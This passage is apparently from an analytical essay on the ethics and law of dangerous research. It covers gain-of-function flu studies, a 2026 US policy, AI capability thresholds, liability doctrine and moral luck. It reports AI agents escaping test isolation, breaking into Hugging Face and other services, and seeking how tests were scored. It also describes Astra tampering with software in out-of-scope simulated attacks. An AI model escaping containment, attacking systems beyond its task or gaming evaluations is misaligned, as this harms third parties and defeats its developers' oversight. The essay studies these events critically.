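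The journals *Science* and *Nature* referred the two papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. For the first time, the board recommended leaving out the details of the methods, though its advice wasn't binding. Flu researchers agreed to suspend the work for three months to allow time for debate, but the pause lasted a year. During the pause, the board changed its mind by twelve votes to six, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

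Nobody accused either team of wanting a pandemic, so there was little to discuss on the intent-based view. The Convention's test gives the same result because the work had a protective purpose. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that their results showed how few mutations the natural virus might need to cause a human pandemic, so governments should watch for those mutations in poultry and improve their plans. Michael Osterholm and David Relman, who sat on the board, replied that many countries with infected poultry lacked the means to detect the mutations in time. They also thought full publication would make it easier for other scientists to build the virus. The dispute was about whether the benefits justified the risks, which the teams' good aims couldn't settle.

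Engel-Glatter is sceptical of judging the work as dangerous in itself. Drawing on McLeish and Nightingale, she argues that calling a technology "dangerous" expresses a view of what might follow from its properties, rather than naming one of them, so experts who agree on the facts may disagree about the danger. Virologists did disagree, partly because experiments on ferrets can't show exactly how the virus would behave in people, and testing it on people would be unethical. She is right that no instrument measures danger. But engineers also have to judge whether a bridge is dangerous, and they still close some bridges despite their disagreements.

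She also thinks that withholding the methods would have been an ineffective precaution, because an amateur couldn't have followed them and a trained team could have worked from textbooks. Secrecy would have significantly delayed such a team without stopping it, and would have hindered honest scientists. She doesn't give the delay much weight, although two extra years might be long enough to prepare a vaccine or catch the plotters. Her argument is mainly about terrorists, but an accidental escape requires no tacit knowledge, and critics feared that publication would encourage more laboratories, some of them careless, to work with the altered virus. Engel-Glatter would address that risk with better laboratory safety.

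One of the laboratories had made its experiment safer by using a less virulent strain. A test of capability gives scientists a reason to do this, but a test of purpose doesn't, since their purpose is the same with either strain. The capability test's most useful effect on defensive research is probably that it leads scientists to ask whether a weaker version would answer the scientific question.

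### American policy since July 2026

The board's reversal didn't end the argument, and the U.S. government issued new policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced them on 20 July. It bars federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or vaccines, changing the species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy also covers making "mirror organisms", which are built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

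The three terms combine the two sides of the dispute, and a good motive is no defence against any of them. "Seeks" is about aims, so it covers a scientist who tries to make a virus more contagious, even if she is likely to fail. "Achieves" covers a scientist who makes one more contagious by accident. She must stop immediately and notify her funders within 24 hours, as the mousepox team would have had to if such a rule had applied to it. "Substantial risk" covers someone who neither wants the outcome nor has reached it.

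For a borderline project, where experts would see more than a trivial chance of one of the outcomes, an independent board must confirm that the project won't become the forbidden kind before a federal agency may fund it. The rule doesn't cover experiments in which such an outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. This is a sensible answer to the worry that precaution forbids everything, though experts could disagree a good deal about what counts as "non-trivial".

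NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives germs new and more harmful abilities. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), written for a campaign group that supports such bans, Wain-Hobson interprets the policy as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He notes that most of its categories come from the 2004 Fink report, in which the US National Academies listed seven "experiments of concern". The 2026 list omits the only item on the 2004 list that named weapons.

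That reading seems right, but a footnote makes the ban less absolute. Under the policy, some research should not happen in any circumstance, yet the footnote says officials should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. If officials take the footnote seriously, a defensive team can still argue that its work is worth the danger, but otherwise the ban covers work whose only purpose is to protect people. The American Society for Microbiology fears the second outcome. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the society's warning that the banned categories are broad and that ending research in them will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather invest in safe facilities and training.

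The policy's limits don't follow the argument from capability either. It bars only federal funding, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop the research everywhere. A virus made in a privately funded laboratory would be just as infectious, but if the laboratory's institution takes no federal money, the policy only encourages it to apply equivalent oversight.

Purely computational work is also exempt, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves foreign bodies on a list of concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent. An AI model that could design a more contagious virus would therefore be legal to build, and the government has promised only to monitor developments. The argument from capability makes this a strange place to draw the line, because the design is the part that people can copy and send abroad. The best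 defence is Engel-Glatter's point that turning a design into a working virus is the hard part.

Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that from 13 October 2026 a US standard requires companies that sell custom-made DNA to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, as well as those that resemble something on a government list. This is an unusually pure test of capability, and it is hard to apply because somebody has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do. Less than two weeks before the change, the promised guidance on how to make these predictions had not appeared.

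### Why capability is not yet risk

A hospital pharmacy holds enough morphine to kill hundreds of people, but the danger depends on who has the key, how closely anyone checks the stock and whether the staff are likely to misuse it. The risk from an AI model likewise depends on its capabilities, who can use it, its safeguards and its propensity to do harm unprompted. Rules about customers don't help with a model that does harm unprompted, because it is dangerous even when only the company that made it uses it.

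Judging models by capability alone can lead to restricting the less dangerous one, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack, its safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in ten of the rest succeeds. That makes one attack a year on average (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1). A newer model doubles the success rate to one in five, but its safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, so the same number of attempts leads to an average of one attack every five years (1,000 × 0.001 × 0.2).

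Defenders of the capability test can reply that the other factors are easier to undo. A thief who copies the files can run the model without the company's filters. Further training can remove a model's habit of refusing, and new managers can loosen the rules on who gets access. Propensity is especially hard to measure, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. These are reasons to treat capability as a ceiling on how bad things could get if the safeguards failed, but not to ignore the safeguards.

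Nearly every capable model is dual use, so a rule that treated any harmful use as decisive would apply to all of them. Grading can avoid this if graders consider where a capability works. Solly, an AI system that plays a bluffing game called Liar's Poker at the level of elite humans, is in one sense a very successful deceiver. Starace and colleagues still place it at level 1, because its bluffs are bids in a game with fixed rules and it couldn't deceive anyone outside that game. General-purpose models are at the other extreme, and only tests of access or conduct can separate their good uses from their bad ones.

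### Danger compared with what already exists

Fouchier's team defended publication partly by saying that people with bad intentions didn't need its paper, because the methods for making similar viruses were already in print. Eckard Wimmer, whose group built a poliovirus from scratch in 2002, made much the same defence. On this view, research should be judged by its marginal danger, meaning how much it adds to what people could do without it.

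Suppose that 2% of people who try to make a certain poison succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 3% succeed when they also have an AI model. The model can help people make the poison, but it accounts for only one of those three percentage points. Testers can measure this difference by giving the same task to two similar groups, only one of which has the model. Asking the model questions about poison shows only what information it can provide, which may be no more than a library contains.

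This is a fair correction to the argument from capability, under which a developer would otherwise be answerable for dangers it did nothing to increase. But it doesn't excuse everything that uses public information. A model that collects scattered facts, corrects mistakes and answers questions at any hour may add a great deal, even if each fact is already published.

The choice of baseline also matters, because comparing each new model only with the one before can hide a large increase made up of small steps. If ten releases each raise the success rate by a tenth over the previous one, the rate ends up about 2.6 times as high, yet a company that allowed any increase of up to a tenth would approve all ten. Comparing every model with what people could do in some fixed year would reveal the total increase, but would also count increases that others had caused against the latest developer. A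 regulator probably needs both comparisons, the first to judge a particular release and the second to judge the industry.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks use both ideas. Anthropic loosely modelled the "AI Safety Levels" in its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* on biosafety levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its High and Critical levels by added danger. High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities could open unprecedented ones. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.

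Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at that level, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

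OpenAI's most serious cybersecurity designation led to a restricted release. Biosafety levels similarly require more containment for greater danger, but a level 4 laboratory keeps Ebola inside the building. OpenAI sells access to the dangerous model and relies on filters to block dangerous output, so the safety of the release depends partly on how reliably those filters work.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute give some idea of what OpenAI's cyber filters hold back. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes simulations in which the institute used a pre-release Astra with the filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase could come from greater ability, greater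 propensity or both, because a model must be able and disposed to attack to complete one. The simulations don't show how often customers will see such behaviour, but they show that a developer needs to know whether a model will attack without being asked, which a Critical rating alone doesn't cover.

Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds raise a different difficulty. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, a higher threshold that concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

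These two statements are compatible, since a model could save an expert team months of work on a known germ without helping it to invent a new one. But the verdict depends on where the company draws the line between substantial help and help with something novel, and that company also runs the tests and sells the model. A model below the line can still be very dangerous, because an attack with a known germ is just as bad for the people it kills. The safeguards for Mythos 5 therefore have to be good enough for the help it can already give.

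## Harm that nobody intended: recklessness, negligence and strict liability

The UK institute's attacks took place in simulations, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and no customer was misusing them. Under a pure intent test OpenAI did nothing wrong, while under the strictest precautionary test it was wrong to build such models at all. Neither answer depends on whether anyone was careless, though most people would probably want to know that. Courts have long judged accidents, and they recognise several grades of responsibility between intentional harm and no liability.

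### The grades of fault

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which many US states have drawn on for their criminal law, lists four guilty states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Below them is strict liability, which holds someone responsible for harm without proof of fault. A farmer who burns off a field beside his neighbour's barn could fall into any of these five categories.

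| Grade | The farmer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | He lights the fire in order to burn down the barn. |
| Knowledge | He only wants a clear field, but he is practically certain that the barn will burn. |
| Recklessness | He realises that the wind may carry the fire to the barn, and lights it anyway. |
| Negligence | He never thinks about the wind, though a careful farmer would have checked it. |
| Strict liability | He checks the forecast, cuts a firebreak and keeps water ready, but a freak gust carries sparks to the barn. |

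Under the Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Knowing about a risk isn't enough. An ambulance driver who slows down, sounds the siren and crosses a red light knows he might hit somebody, but he isn't reckless, because he has a good reason and has taken care.

The line between recklessness and negligence depends on what was in the person's mind. In *R v G* (2003), an English case, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out by itself. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The trial court convicted them of arson because a reasonable adult would have seen the danger. The House of Lords quashed the convictions because a person is reckless only about a risk he has noticed. An adult who made the same mistake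 might still have had to pay for the damage because he was negligent.

On the pure intent-based view, the farmer does wrong only in the first row. Under the Seas at Risk rule, he may not light the fire in any of them, because there is always a small doubt. Someone with a milder intent-based view could extend it to recklessness fairly easily, since a reckless person also chooses to expose others to a danger he knows about. Negligence is harder to include, because the careless farmer never chose to endanger the barn. The usual answer is that he could have checked the wind and had a duty to do so, as Forge's railway guard had a duty to check the doors.

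### What the companies' agents did

OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when agents left the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. According to *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026), the test often set impossible tasks.

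The damage seems to have been modest. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives Hugging Face's own account, in which the agents were active in its systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to cybersecurity tests, and the company reported no effect on customers' other models and data.

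*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the break-in, when Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and disclosed a week later that its agents had also broken into several other public services. On 26 August it published a longer account attributing the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also paused part of its training for two weeks that month.

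More cases came to light as people looked for them. The California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit in November, lists attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. The targets included RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and Australian government websites. Agents had entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 attacks succeeded.

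Other developers had similar incidents. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One case affected 15 computer systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself, stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Meta and Google have also disclosed cases. McCabe writes in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that the attacks reported since July all happened without the knowledge of the systems' creators.

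On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent got out again during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that the company detected this within minutes, but that no automatic stop was triggered and the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes a company statement that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

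### What the developer knew

Nobody seriously claims that OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's test would have gone better if every agent had stayed inside the test environment, so the attack was neither the company's goal nor a means to it.

It is harder to settle whether a developer knew that harm would happen. Before July, OpenAI could hardly have been practically certain that its agents would attack this particular company. But a developer that runs a great many tests may be practically certain that such an attack will happen eventually. Suppose each test has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an agent out, and the developer runs 50,000 independent tests. It should expect about five escapes, and the chance of at least one is about 99.3%. The developer is then like Anscombe's motorway engineers, who can predict how many people will die but not which ones. Criminal courts don't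 usually treat that kind of prediction as knowledge of each death, since that would make every large builder a killer, but a developer that can make it can't describe an escape as a surprise.

A developer might also deliberately avoid finding out what its system is doing, which American courts call wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that someone counts as knowing a fact if he believes that it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A laboratory would meet this test if it turned off its logs because it thought they would very probably show that its system was causing harm. If its staff just never got round to reading the logs, that would be negligence at most, unless somebody had realised what might be happening.

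It is sometimes unclear which employees' knowledge counts as the company's. One engineer may see a strange connection to the internet, another may know that the model is running without its usual safeguards, and the two may never talk. In a 1987 case about the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Other courts have refused to do this. Morally, it seems better to treat the scattered knowledge as evidence of a badly run company. No individual made the choice that recklessness requires, but the managers should have made sure that both engineers' reports reached the same person.

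### Reckless, or merely careless

California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The two verbs describe different degrees of fault. A manager who ignores a sign has seen it and decided to carry on, which is reckless if the danger is substantial and his reason is poor. A manager who misses it is at most negligent. California's lawyers don't have to choose between the two yet, but anyone who wants to judge the company does. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, has used the stronger language, saying in a newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a still stronger allegation from a separate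 suit by a non-profit group.

The reduced safeguards don't establish recklessness by themselves. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is has to test it without the filters that make it refuse. But the reason for removing the filters is also a reason to strengthen the containment around the test. A developer that relies on ordinary containment has increased the danger both by choosing a capable model and by removing its filters. If its managers understood this and went ahead to save a few weeks, they were reckless. If they sincerely believed that the containment was strong enough, whether they were negligent depends on whether a careful developer would have believed it too.

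Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A person is negligent if he omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces that probability. Suppose that monitoring its AI agents day and night costs a laboratory $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a harmful escape from 10% to 1%. If an escape would cost outsiders $50 million on average, the monitoring prevents $4.5 million of expected loss a year, and a laboratory that omits it is negligent. If an escape would cost only $10 million, the monitoring prevents $900,000 of expected loss, and the laboratory may omit it.

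Nobody had good figures for P or L in early 2026, so a court would have had to rely on rougher evidence, such as what other careful people were doing. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, appeals to something like this in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), where he says the lawsuit seems to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. This has some force as a complaint about fairness, but it is a weak defence against negligence. In the *T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose at the time, but Hand's court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slower than it should be to adopt a sensible precaution.

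### How a warning changes the answer

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions Bonta's point that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. General warnings like these are weaker evidence of recklessness than he suggests. Every driver knows that cars kill people, but that doesn't make every driver reckless. A driver whose brakes failed yesterday is in a different position because he has reason to think his own car is dangerous. A developer is in a similar position if a model has already escaped from the same kind of test, or if its own security staff have reported a gap in the containment.

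Agents entered the Medicare portal in June, before they attacked Hugging Face, but California says the other attacks were discovered after July. So the June intrusion couldn't have warned OpenAI unless somebody there already knew of it. It might still show that the monitoring was poor, which is evidence of negligence. California also says that misuse of outside services was visible in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and this matters more if the state can prove it.

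After the July incident, OpenAI couldn't claim that the September escape was a surprise. It noticed the escape within minutes, whereas in July it had taken days and a message from the victim. But the system ran for another two hours after the alarm because OpenAI hadn't decided who should turn it off. That oversight might have been only negligent before a first accident, but two months after a similar one it is closer to recklessness, because the company had every reason to ask what would happen when the alarm sounded. Its decision to pause training afterwards counts in its favour, since it suggests that OpenAI took the risk seriously, even if it should have paused earlier.

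The attack on Hugging Face was also a warning to every other company. A summary of Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see cyber incidents by AI agents as foreseeable, and will expect companies that use advanced agents to have reasonable protection against them. A small firm that released an agent onto the internet in May 2026 might have been thought unlucky if it caused harm, but by the end of the year the same conduct looked careless.

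### The lawsuits by December 2026

Prosecutors and campaigners have mostly used older laws. McCabe reports that legal experts consider liability clear in some cases. In others, these laws are largely untested against AI companies, and it can be hard to show what a company intended or knew. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, notes that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

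Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that OpenAI's agents had not attacked, apparently filed the first suit over the Hugging Face hack. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, says in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) that he acted because Hugging Face had indicated it wouldn't. LASST argues that the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

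LASST's case against OpenAI depends on proving knowledge. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the Californian anti-hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. LASST also relies on a law in force since 1 January 2026, under which a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. That stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST still has to show that the company acted knowingly, which will be difficult if OpenAI really learned of the attack from its victim.

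California's own suit avoids much of that difficulty. Bonta's office sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November. He had already subpoenaed OpenAI for information, and he says it answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The suit accuses the company of misleading people about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI wanted anybody's computers attacked. It is asking a court to order changes, fine each defendant up to $2,500 for every violation, and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would be at most $400,000. It might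 count differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading claim.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone furthest. In June he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT's users, after prosecutors examined a gunman's conversations with the chatbot. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. He calls ChatGPT a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" and cites the agents' break-ins, some of which happened without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

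Uthmeier also quotes company leaders' requests for government action as though they were confessions. It would be odd if asking for rules always counted against a company, because that would discourage other companies from asking. The quotations do help to establish that the company was aware of the danger, but they don't settle whether the risk was unjustified. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* described the motion as awaiting a decision, and Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions no ruling.

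A group of 15 states also wants answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Reuters reported on 30 September that an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. The next day Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy unveiled an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over a different matter, the design of ChatGPT and its safety claims (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

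As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable for a break-in by its own agents, and no party appears to have settled. The closest ruling was about secrecy in another case. On 3 December a federal judge ordered OpenAI to make public most of a school attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

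### Paying without fault

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, thinks there is a simpler way to decide who should pay. Most American liability for accidents depends on negligence, but some activities remain seriously dangerous even when everyone is careful. Blasting with dynamite is necessary for tunnels and mines, for example, but debris will sometimes land where nobody expected it. Courts call such activities ultrahazardous, or abnormally dangerous, and whoever carries them out generally has to pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were.

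Porcaro argues that advanced AI fits this description by its developers' own account. They say that their models are rapidly becoming better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. It follows that some danger to digital infrastructure will remain whatever they do. Under his proposal, the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it might be jointly and severally liable, which means a victim could recover the whole loss from either of them. Judges and juries wouldn't have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care requires. Companies would have a financial reason to develop better safeguards, and they couldn't leave strangers to bear the cost of their accidents.

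After paying $2 million for monitoring, the laboratory in the earlier calculation still has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident, which is an expected loss of $500,000. Suppose the tests are worth $400,000 a year to the laboratory after all its costs. Under a negligence rule, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so it runs the tests, although the expected loss to other people is greater than its own gain. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $500,000 and cancels them. Both rules give people a reason to be careful, but strict liability also gives them a reason to consider whether a dangerous activity is worth doing.

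Strict liability might make companies more candid, too. In a negligence suit, an engineer's worried email is evidence against her employer, so a company's lawyers may prefer that she didn't write it. Under strict liability the company has to pay either way, so the email doesn't increase what it owes, but the company would still gain by hiding the accident.

Porcaro admits that a court might not accept his argument. Courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for activities that threaten physical harm to people or property, and most cyberattacks cause financial loss or expose data. He thinks judges could extend it, particularly when an attack has physical effects, and that state legislatures could do so directly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an abnormally dangerous activity also must not be one of common usage. Hundreds of millions of people use AI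 models to write letters, so "advanced AI" is almost certainly too broad a category. A narrower one, such as testing models on attack skills with the safeguards off, would fit much better and would not cover a dentist whose booking assistant goes wrong.

The Hugging Face attack may be a poor example of the need for strict liability, although Porcaro calls it perfect. In a 1990 case, *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because the leak seemed to result from carelessness, which ordinary negligence law can deal with. California's account of the July attack also describes carelessness, with flawed barriers, missing oversight and warning signs that nobody acted on. If that account is right, a negligence claim could succeed without a new rule. Porcaro's argument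 is more useful for a future accident in which the developer took every reasonable precaution. Present law would leave the victims of such an accident with nothing, and such accidents will probably be common if, as he believes, no safeguard is reliable.

Even under strict liability, there must be someone to sue. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, observes that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. An agent that copied itself to a rented server and paid its own bills might have no identifiable owner. Lopez says nobody has documented such a system, but he thinks current technology would allow it. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages does little to discourage it from risking losses larger than its value.

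Strict liability determines who pays for harm without deciding whether anyone did wrong. A careful blasting company that pays for a neighbour's broken windows has nothing to apologise for, and it can go on blasting. The rule appeals to people who disagree about the morals of AI developers because they can still agree that developers should pay for the harm they cause. But paying doesn't absolve a company that did wrong, so one that skipped monitoring owes its victims an admission of fault as well as compensation.

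### Luck

Imagine two laboratories that leave out the same precautions for the same reason, and AI agents escape from both. One group reaches an abandoned website and stops. The other reaches a hospital's records, and a patient dies because the doctors can't see what she is allergic to. The laboratories were equally careless, and neither controlled where its agents went, but most people would blame the second far more, and a court would treat it more harshly.

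Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel's puzzle comes from two beliefs that nearly everyone holds. One is that people deserve blame only for what they can control. The other is that a driver who neglects his brakes and kills a child is guilty of something much worse than one who does the same and gets home safely. Whether a child runs into the road is a matter of luck, so it seems that we must give up one of these beliefs.

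One response is that a bad outcome is only evidence of carelessness. People rarely know exactly how careless someone was, and careless people have more accidents. If half of all laboratories run a 10% risk of a harmful escape and the other half a 1% risk, then about ten in every 11 laboratories that have an escape are from the riskier half. So it is reasonable to suspect a laboratory of carelessness after an accident. But this doesn't explain the case of the two laboratories, because we already know they were equally careless.

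The philosopher Michael Zimmerman answers that the second laboratory is responsible for more, including a death, but is no more to blame. Only the second has to face the family, compensate them for their loss and explain itself in public, though both have the same reason to be ashamed. This seems about right. The July attack involved five datasets related to testing, and the victim chose not to sue. But if OpenAI was careless, its carelessness was as bad as it would have been if the agents had ended up in a hospital's systems.

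Luck also distorts judgement in the other direction. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who were told how an event had turned out thought that outcome had been more likely all along. When Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", he already knows that it happened. A fair judge would try to imagine the evidence as it looked to OpenAI's staff on 8 July, when the signs that now stand out were mixed with thousands that meant nothing.

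### Wrongness and punishment

The psychologist Fiery Cushman found that ordinary people give different moral judgments depending on which question they are asked. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), he gave volunteers short stories that independently varied whether a character wanted to cause harm, whether she believed her act would cause it, and whether the harm happened. In one story, a student called Jenny is welding a sculpture with a partner who is holding the metal. Depending on the version, she wants to burn her partner's hand or only to finish the work, she does or doesn't believe the heat will reach the hand, and the hand does or doesn't get burned. The volunteers judged how wrong or permissible the act was, or how much blame or punishment the character deserved.

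People judged wrongness and permissibility mainly by the character's state of mind, and her beliefs mattered more than her desires. When they judged blame and punishment, they also gave weight to whether she had caused harm. So if Jenny expects to burn her partner but fails, people would judge her act about as wrong as if she had succeeded, but they would punish her less.

Cushman also studied reactions to stories about failed attempts. In one, a runner tries to kill a rival by adding an ingredient to his food, wrongly believing that the rival is allergic to it. People wanted to punish the runner less if the rival happened to die of something else in the same meal than if he survived, even though the runner did exactly the same thing in both versions. Cushman's explanation is that people use two processes. They start from an act and consider what the person had in mind, but they also start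 from a harm and look for whoever caused it. When they find another cause for the harm, they focus less on the would-be killer.

These results are awkward for both sides of the dispute about AI. Someone who thinks research is wrong mainly because of its aim would expect desire to matter most, but people gave more weight to belief, which for a developer means what it expected its systems to do. Someone who thinks only the danger matters would expect the state of mind to count for little. However, Cushman's characters mostly either believed they would cause harm or didn't, whereas a developer usually believes that harm is possible. His stories were also about individuals, so they don't show how people would judge a company whose staff disagreed about the danger.

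If people punish mainly after harm has occurred, a careless but lucky developer will seldom be punished. Lawsuits have the same weakness, since they usually require a victim, and LASST had trouble qualifying as one. Traffic law deals with this by punishing drunk drivers who get home safely, and punishing them more if they kill someone. California's plan to collect a penalty for every violation, including those that hurt nobody, would do something similar for laboratories. It would work only if the state could learn about all the escapes, and OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them.

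## The defence that others will build it anyway

A company that admits its systems are dangerous still has to explain why it builds them, even if it improves monitoring and pays promptly for accidents. A common explanation is that somebody else will build them anyway. Scher and colleagues note, for example, that Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence because he thinks it would happen without him.

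Anthropic gives a more careful version of this defence in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic calls its work a "calculated bet". It believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

### The steps of the argument

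Written out in full, the defence runs as follows:

1. Other people will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. We would build it more safely than the people who would take our place.
3. It is permissible to do something dangerous if someone else would otherwise do it more dangerously.
4. So we may build it, and perhaps we should.

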